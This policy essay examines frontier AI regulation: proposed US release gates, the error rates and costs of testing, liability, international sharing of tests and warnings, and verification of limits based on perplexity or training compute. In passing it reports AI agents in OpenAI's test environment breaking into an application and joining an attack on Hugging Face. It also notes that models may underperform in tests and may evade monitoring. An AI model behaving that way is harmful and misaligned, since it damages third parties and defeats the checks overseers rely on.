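The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act announced it as a bipartisan House bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it would have overridden so many state laws. The July bill let the government suspend a model's development or deployment,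 according to the Foundation for American Innovation, and took precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone but sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies could still have trouble predicting what the regulator would block.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create the clearest release gate by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

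An earlier draft from Senate negotiators would have allowed unsafe models to be blocked and imposed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

The companies disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model's release. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models when governments first took up the subject. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 is milder. It would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that the requirement would therefore bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.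 She also warns that if Congress overrode state laws before the federal tests existed, neither system would be working.

Anthropic's blueprint, published eight days after OpenAI's, draws on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Under the blueprint, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Two days later, an order that was not based on such tests blocked Anthropic's own models. Anthropic repeated that the government should have this power only under a process set by law.

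Google has also published a blueprint. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* judges all three insufficient, because no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That judgment seems harsh on Anthropic's plan, under which a model that failed could not stay on the market.

ARI's plan would set minimum standards first and keep an emergency power for dangers the standards had missed. Named senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release, order specific safeguards, or recall the model. Their order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

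Under this rule, the government could have acted just as fast on 12 June. But its order would have expired the following Monday at 5:21 pm unless officials had gone to court. Their evidence would probably have failed there, because weaker models could also find the same flaws. The actual controls lasted 18 days. ARI's rule would still need a safeguard to stop officials from letting one order lapse and immediately issuing another. Judges would also need quick access to classified evidence and technical advice.

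The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission a power of this kind. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate", though the Act does not require approval before release. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the company and accept binding promises instead. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, and it risks a fine if it refuses to comply. The "necessary and appropriate" standard is looser than ARI's, so its effect depends heavily on how the Commission and the courts interpret it.

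### How often would a gate be wrong?

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year for testing before release, and 2 are dangerous enough to hold back. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. In an average year it stops 1.6 dangerous models and misses 0.4, or about one every two and a half years. It also stops 1.8 safe models, so more than half of the 3.4 models it stops are safe.

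A stricter test might catch 95% of the dangerous models but wrongly flag 30% of the safe ones. The regulator could instead give every flagged model a slower second test. The last row of the table shows this option, assuming that the second test confirms 90% of the flagged models that are dangerous and clears 80% of those that are safe.

| Gate | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held |
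|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary test | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Stricter test | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary test, then a second test | 1.44 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The second test avoids most of the wrongful holds but lets more dangerous models through. The stricter test stops 0.3 more dangerous models but causes 3.6 more wrongful holds, or 12 for each additional dangerous model stopped. If a wrongful hold costs $50 million, stopping each additional dangerous model costs $600 million, so the stricter test makes sense only if a dangerous release would do more than $600 million in damage.

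These results depend heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, the ordinary test stops about 12 safe models for every dangerous one. A gate should therefore apply only to models that already have a fair chance of being dangerous, such as those that beat every earlier model at hacking.

### Why open weights leave no second chance

A developer that hosts its model on its own servers can correct a mistake by switching the model off, as Anthropic did within hours. Suppose a dangerous model causes $50 million of damage a month and officials take three months to recognise the problem. A hosted model would do $150 million of damage before it was switched off, too little to justify the stricter test. If anyone can download the weights, the damage continues until defences can stop it. After three years it would total $1.8 billion, three times the cost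 of catching one more dangerous model with the stricter test.

The same model may therefore need stricter testing if its developer plans to publish the weights. Testers should also examine it without safeguards, because users can remove them from their own copies. As a compromise, the developer could host the model for several months before publishing the weights. This would reveal some dangers while a recall was still possible, but it would delay researchers and small companies that need their own copy.

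An American law that stopped a company from publishing a model's weights could face a free-speech challenge. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, which consist of billions of numbers that no human can read.

### Who should pay for the mistakes?

A wrongful hold costs the developer sales and deprives customers, including defenders, of a useful tool. Making the developer bear a short delay is reasonable, since it profits from the release and has most of the evidence. After a fixed period, perhaps the 30 days in the June order, the government should have to give written reasons for continuing the hold. Without this requirement, cautious officials will tend to overuse holds, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom notice the benefits of a model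 they delayed.

If a dangerous model passes evaluation, outsiders bear the losses it causes unless the law makes the developer pay. In a negligence case, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they need only show that its product caused the harm. Strict liability suits cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim had no relationship with OpenAI and would struggle to prove what went wrong inside OpenAI's test environment. The SAFE AI Act draft seems intended for such cases.

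Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful where no regulator has thought to look, but it works poorly for the largest dangers. Consider a company worth $20 billion with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $500 million is worth buying. But the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $200 million, and it will not buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the company's expected loss and the expected damage. American nuclear operators, for example, must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage.

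A company that passed a government test may ask for protection from lawsuits. Medical device makers gained such protection in 2008, when the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a device blocks many claims by injured patients. A similar rule for the gate in the example would leave the victims of the 0.4 missed models with nobody to sue and give developers less reason to report a flaw that the testers had overlooked. ARI's rule against immunity would prevent this. OpenAI's blueprint rejects a blanket exemption for severe harms, but Khan notes that it states this only as a principle and leaves Congress to work out the standard.

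### Are gates worth the trouble?

The argument for gates is that disclosure alone is too weak, since the American state laws let a developer accurately report a catastrophic risk and keep selling the model. A gate would stop the sale and hold every covered company to the same rule.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that certification can miss a danger, and why regulators also need the power to recall what they have approved. The FAA certified the plane after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The agency then prevented further deaths by grounding the plane for 20 months, until Boeing had fixed it.

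Delay is the most common objection. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) prefers standards that develop from practice, and warns that licensing could come to shield established companies from competition. The risk firm RANE (2026) argues that the summer's restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory.

The delays were modest. GPT-5.6 waited 13 days for its general release, and even a 30-day hold is short compared with the four to seven months by which open-weight models recently trailed closed ones in hacking. A company can also keep training its next model during a hold. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes clamping down just before release because it does not slow the frontier, but for the same reason a short hold reduces a country's technical lead only slightly. Unpredictable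 holds do more damage, because businesses can plan around a 30-day review but not around a model suddenly becoming unavailable on a Friday evening.

A better objection is that a gate only delays the danger. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind Anthropic's and open ones less than a year. If he is right, a hold is useful mainly when defenders use the time to repair their systems. The June order provided for this with a clearing house where companies and agencies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Keeping a model from everyone, including defenders, as the directive in effect did, wastes that time.

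Approval requirements at release also don't cover what happens earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale the same day one of OpenAI's test agents broke into the application on Modal, and agents running Sol then joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents had reduced safeguards, so the government may have been right to approve the public version. But its review had concentrated on who could buy the model, when the danger was inside OpenAI's own network.

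The most serious objection is the risk of political misuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other. There were grounds for suspicion in June. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic for months. In July, Sam Altman confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company with the administration that had just approved its model.

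The government restricted both companies, but it ordered Anthropic and only asked OpenAI, so the evidence of a grudge against Anthropic is mixed. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". This uncertainty is harmful because companies and the public cannot trust even a justified order if they cannot tell it from a vindictive one.

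The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to come with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule it. Published criteria would make those checks much more effective. If two models got the same test result and the government held back only one, its developer could show a judge that the two had been treated differently. The June order makes that comparison hard by keeping the threshold classified. Officials have some reason for secrecy, since developers could train their models for a published hacking test and attackers could learn from it what the government fears. But a judge could see the test in confidence, and the government could still publish which kinds of result lead to a hold, who decides and how long it may last.

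## How can governments coordinate their rules?

A government can hold back a model made by a company in its territory, but it has much less power over models from abroad, which can do harm wherever there is an internet connection.

### Why one country's rules may not be enough

A criminal can use an AI model to shut down a hospital in another country, and that country's government may have no authority over the criminal or the model's developer. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces an exchange from 30 November in which the British prime minister told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Rules that applied only to British developers would probably have prevented few of these attacks.

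Developers can also respond to a strict rule by moving elsewhere or withholding products. Moving is slow, and it doesn't exempt a developer from a rule that covers everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's does. Withholding a product is easier. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer in the EU its new Llama models that handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The EU market is large enough that most developers come back to it, but a small country that adopted the same rule alone might go without the model.

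National rules can also miss foreign developers by accident. CAISI (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. At that rate, it would first pass $500 million in 2028, so the full duties in the American state laws could not apply to Z.ai before 2029, however capable its models were.

### Is the American lead too small to risk?

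Governments are reluctant to act alone mainly because they fear falling behind. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which placed above Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in a ranking of website coding. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), it had "all but erased" the American lead. David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House on technology, used the model to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

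Within a week, the British and American testing institutes published a joint study of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 of the tasks, models had to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into an attack. The strongest models gained the ability to run any code in about 20 of these tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Still, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

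The size of the gap depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days.

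The gap in hacking looks wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. NIST's testers found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models overall, in tests that included some questions developers could not have trained on. The AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months for hacking may be slightly too high because, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges, its testers did little to bring out the open models' best performance. These comparisons cover only released models, so they don't show how far ahead companies' unreleased models are.

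Some rules could erase a three-month American lead over China, while others would only shorten it. Suppose regulation made American developers permanently 10% slower while Chinese developers kept their pace. The Americans would lose about 36 days a year, so a 93-day lead would disappear in two and a half years. A 30-day hold on each release would shorten the lead by 30 days in total, however many models it covered, because developers could keep training new models during the hold. Governments that fear a race therefore have good reason to avoid rules that slow research unless rivals accept them too, but much less reason to avoid testing and disclosure.

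### Shared evidence and shared tests

Governments can cooperate most easily by agreeing on the facts. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which experts summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The report has given governments a common vocabulary, including a definition of loss of control, but the United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

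The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel has a better claim to represent the world than a group that began at a British summit, but it is not allowed to examine military uses. It reports to an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026.

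Governments have found it harder to agree on what to do about the evidence. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds, and Britain and the United States refused to sign its statement. CSIS observes that international meetings have since turned towards investment, adoption and national sovereignty.

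Technical cooperation has been more durable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, not including China. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the British press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' joint tests show why common methods matter. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 96.4% in the United States, 94.8% in Britain and 89.9% in Singapore. If 92% had been the threshold for a dangerous ability, the model would have crossed it in two countries and passed as safe in the third. The institutes shared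 their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

On a reading test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions, and its scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. Another country can therefore use a score only if it comes with the exact instructions.

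In 2025 the network went on to test two open-weight models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes 6,000 newly translated prompts and more than 130,000 prompts about cybersecurity. Nine members, all but the United States, then tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks involving fraud or private information, and the other in about 23%. The AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and language, and were usually more lenient.

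The testers' equipment also failed in the hacking tests. A search of the logs found signs of faulty virtual machines in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A regulator that received only the scores could have taken failures caused by broken software as evidence that a model was harmless.

These exercises used small sets of mostly public questions, and none determined whether a company could release anything. But they gave the institutes practice at finding out why their results differed. The British-American study of Kimi K3 shows that two institutes can now quickly produce a shared answer to a political question.

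### Shared reports and warnings

Governments have also tried to make companies' reports comparable. The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, launched a questionnaire in which companies can explain how they follow the code. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had answered in time for the OECD's first analysis that September. Anyone can read and compare the answers, but answering is voluntary and the OECD doesn't verify them. The questionnaire would be more useful if regulators accepted it in place of some of their own forms.

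Incident sharing is less developed. The OECD collects AI incidents mainly from news reports, so it misses whatever companies report in confidence. In 2025 it proposed 29 common criteria for describing incidents. Suppose OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office. California, where OpenAI is based, did not require a report, and no public agreement obliged the AI Office to pass one on. No one clearly had a duty to warn the foreign government whose health databases, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI's agents also targeted.

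California's law lets its emergency office share incident reports with other parts of the state government and with the federal government, but does not mention foreign regulators. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. California could add a similar provision without waiting for a treaty.

### One test for London, Brussels and Sacramento

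Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own. No government yet does this. Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute spends four weeks testing a new American model's hacking ability, and the developer wants the EU and California to accept the result. If each repeated the work in turn, testing would take 12 weeks instead of four, and two more organisations would handle a version of the model without safeguards.

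Under present law, the London testers' result would help the developer only a little. The European Commission may appoint independent experts, perhaps including those testers, to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it would make the final judgement itself. California requires no particular test, so the developer would just describe the London evaluation in its transparency report. Recognising the result would save little time there unless the state began requiring tests.

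| What must match | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| **Model** | London tests one version, and customers in Europe get a later one with more powerful tools |
| **Danger** | Brussels also wants to know about large-scale manipulation, which London did not test |
| **Method** | London allows the model too little computation to satisfy Brussels |
| **Tester** | Sacramento bars testers with financial ties that London permits |
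| **Expiry** | An update cancels the result in Brussels but not in Sacramento |

The three authorities could use different thresholds. Suppose the model completes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Brussels could require extra safeguards above a 20% success rate, and Sacramento above 50%. Both could use the same test if London reported the number of successes instead of "pass" or "fail". But with only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%, which includes both thresholds. London would have to run more attempts than it might need for its own decision.

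Confidentiality would take more negotiation. The developer would have to let the institute share the results, and the British government might withhold classified parts. California would probably have to exempt foreign test reports from public records requests, as it does incident reports. As a state, California cannot make a treaty, but it could sign a non-binding memorandum with the British government and put the confidentiality protections in its own law.

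The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) supports publishing a test's purpose and method without its most sensitive details. That is enough for the public, but EU regulators would also need to see the transcripts, because shared logs revealed the errors in the joint tests. They should be able to repeat a sample of the work, inspect the institute, and suspend recognition if they found serious mistakes.

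Governments that all rely on one test also share its mistakes. If a test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, three independent tests with the same error rates would all miss a given dangerous model less than 1% of the time, but at least one would wrongly flag a given safe model 27% of the time. Real tests overlap, so repeating them would help less. It makes sense for authorities to share the routine tests and for each to spend the time it saves on dangers the others have not examined.

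### Who would sign a binding agreement?

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first legally binding treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU have signed it. But it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, lets each country choose how to cover private companies, and sets no limits on dangerous capabilities. A treaty that set such limits would also need a way for rival countries to verify one another's compliance.

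*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write common rules: the countries that signed a declaration at Seoul, those countries plus China, and a much wider membership like that of the International Organization for Standardization. The Seoul group scores high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. It could write detailed safety thresholds soon, but it would leave out China, which makes the best open-weight models. According to the paper, all three groups could work at the same time.

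**The United States** prefers to deal with countries one at a time. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 promotes exports of American AI and commits the government to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In September 2025, an American official told the UN that his government rejected global governance of AI. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump also rejects the global rules Britain wants, although the two countries are building an AI defence partnership. American officials still take part in joint tests, so technical work may be the most that the US government will accept for now.

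**China** asks for more international governance, mainly through the UN. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, from July 2025, calls for helping poorer countries and sharing open-source technology more widely, and China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. These positions suit a country whose companies gain influence by giving models away, but official Chinese guidance also recognises loss of control and misuse for weapons as dangers. A better test of China's intentions than these statements would be whether it lets foreign institutes examine its best models before their weights are public.

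**The EU** has its own law but could still use foreign tests, since under the AI Act officials must take "international approaches" into account in codes of practice. CSIS finds that the EU and the American states already agree on four basic duties: companies must have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them.

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker an agreement on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the agreement, called the "Manchester Compact", on 30 November 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.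 Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the AI companies. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

Nearly every government could accept these principles, which makes them attractive, but they are weak because they don't yet specify which models they cover or what happens to a developer that refuses to comply. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek the agreement before it introduces its own AI law. That order weakens its negotiating position, since it would be asking other governments to require checks that British law does not.

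**Countries without frontier developers** mostly want access, money and a say in the rules. African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund at a meeting in Kigali in 2025. Some countries also want protection. Several of the 21 leaders who called for mandatory testing this year represent countries that build no frontier models. These countries have useful knowledge to offer in return. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the network's test of agents. Canada's team found that agents working in Farsi sometimes completed less of a harmful task because they used the tools badly, and the team expected the agents to become more dangerous as their Farsi improved. Developers that test mainly in English could easily miss this risk.

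### When one government knows first

Governments can't coordinate well if only some of them know what a new model can do. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it briefed American and British officials. According to Chatham House, the EU negotiated for weeks and got an offer of access to Mythos in early June, but lost it days later when Washington barred foreigners from the company's new models. The ban also shut out cyber defenders in allied countries. In *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, Manthorpe describes "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI".

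The G7 discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Chatham House expects this to increase other countries' fears of falling behind in capabilities and cybersecurity. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which could help them interpret a warning. But the institute depends on American companies for access to their models, and another export order could cut it off.

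The United States has good reason to limit who can use a dangerous model, since each new user adds to the risk of a leak. That reason applies much less to warnings about the flaws such a model finds. A hospital in Nairobi doesn't need Mythos to repair a flaw that Mythos found, but it needs to learn about the flaw in time. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI reports that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. If defenders in one country publish a fix early, they may expose everyone who hasn't yet received it.

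A modest agreement could require governments to warn each other about serious new AI capabilities but leave access to the models to negotiation. A government that learned of such a capability would have to tell the other members within a fixed time what kind of systems were at risk and how to protect them. This would be much easier for governments to accept than a common licensing rule, and it would help even countries that have no testing institute.

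### What made other standards bind?

Banking regulators formed the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of a German bank caused losses abroad. Their 1988 accord called for banks to have capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. The accord had no legal force, but American and British regulators had agreed on a common standard the year before and could have applied it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan, whose banks needed both markets, joined them. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rules.

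AI has a similar concentration of market power, because few developers would give up both American and European customers, but it lacks a measure as settled as a capital ratio. Basel also shows what can happen when companies assess their own risks. From 2004 the rules let large banks calculate risk with their own models, and many of those banks turned out to have far too little capital in the 2008 crisis.

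Civil aviation comes closer to mutual recognition. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must accept one another's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. Airlines need permission to land abroad, so a country that ignores the standards can lose its routes. American regulators have restricted airlines from countries with poor oversight since the 1990s, and the EU bans unsafe airlines outright. A hosted AI model also needs access to foreign markets, but people can run downloaded weights in a country without its permission.

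The aviation system also depends on trust that can disappear quickly. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the plane. Europe did the same a day later, and the American regulator that had certified the plane followed a day after that. European regulators then insisted on reviewing the repairs themselves. An AI agreement would need to give countries the same right to stop relying on another country's approval in an emergency.

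The members of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, examine one another and publish lists of countries with weak controls. The organization has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, but banks treat business with the listed countries as riskier. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being put on its "grey list" reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. But many countries have passed the recommended laws without enforcing them well, and governments still seize only a tiny share of criminal money.

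A list of countries that supervise AI developers badly could work in a similar way if cloud companies, insurers and investors avoided developers based there. The pressure would be strongest on small countries that want to attract developers with lax rules, so developers would have fewer places to move to avoid stricter ones. It would have the least effect on the United States and China, which have the most important developers and could retaliate against anyone who listed them.

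## How could countries check that an international limit on AI is being kept?

The United States and China are unlikely to slow their AI companies unless each can check that the other is doing the same. What they can check depends on what they agree to limit.

A limit on training computation is the easiest to check, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A limit on measured capability would track danger more closely, but inspectors can test only the models they know about, and a model may perform below its ability in tests. Inspectors could check a limit on deployment by looking at what companies sell, but such a limit would not cover models that companies use only internally.

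Governments could also limit the pace of progress. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a cap on the computation that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work toward the cap than let a company avoid it by relabeling its research. Another option is a waiting period. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to wait a set number of days before using a new model that advances the frontier for AI research.

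Both rules would require inspectors to know what the chips in a data centre are doing, which is much harder than counting them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computation. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

### Limits based on perplexity

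On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding one. Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, as the yardstick.

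Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1/2 to the next word of a text and 1/8 to the word after that. Their product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the model's typical probability per word. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 here.

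OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published the company's own scores there. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He wants companies to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

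Such a limit could take effect soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), objecting mainly that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which has produced many recent gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but Faisal reports scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.88, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore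 have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

Kaplan also objects that perplexity is easy to game. A company could leave computer code out of a model's early training, score badly enough on the test to stay within the limit, and then add the code in a later stage that the limit does not measure. In Kaplan's view, a limit would also push companies towards smaller base models with heavier and possibly less safe reinforcement learning.

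Companies also split text into tokens differently, which makes their loss per token hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16, they score 1.0 and 0.75 per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to the limit than they are. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would correct for this if everyone used the same test text, but OpenAI's test text comes from its private code.

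Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If that also held for closed models, which is far from certain, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though that would still be a large effect.

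Kaplan's objections to a limit on perplexity alone are strong, but Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan would also share loss figures, along with a capability score for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies. Their plans are therefore closer than they seem, but both start from models that companies disclose, and rival countries would also have to worry about undeclared models.

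### How many chips would a secret training run need?

Nvidia's H100 chip, on sale since 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast, so about 11,600 of them could reach the threshold in the same time.

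The figures in the table are based on an assumed 100-day run and assumed power use of roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| Training computation | H100 chips | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| **10^26 FLOP** | 29,000 chips, 40 megawatts | 11,600 chips, 23 megawatts |
| **10^25 FLOP** | 2,900 chips, 4 megawatts | 1,160 chips, 2.3 megawatts |
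| **10^24 FLOP** | 290 chips, 0.4 megawatts | 116 chips, 0.2 megawatts |

A new site that draws 40 megawatts is hard to hide, because that is enough power for more than 30,000 American homes. But if better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability tenfold, the training run would need only 1,160 Blackwell chips and about as much power as a hospital uses.

Efficiency gains are already making the present threshold less useful. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Another user replied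 that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26. Either way, the limit would have to fall over time to keep restricting the same abilities.

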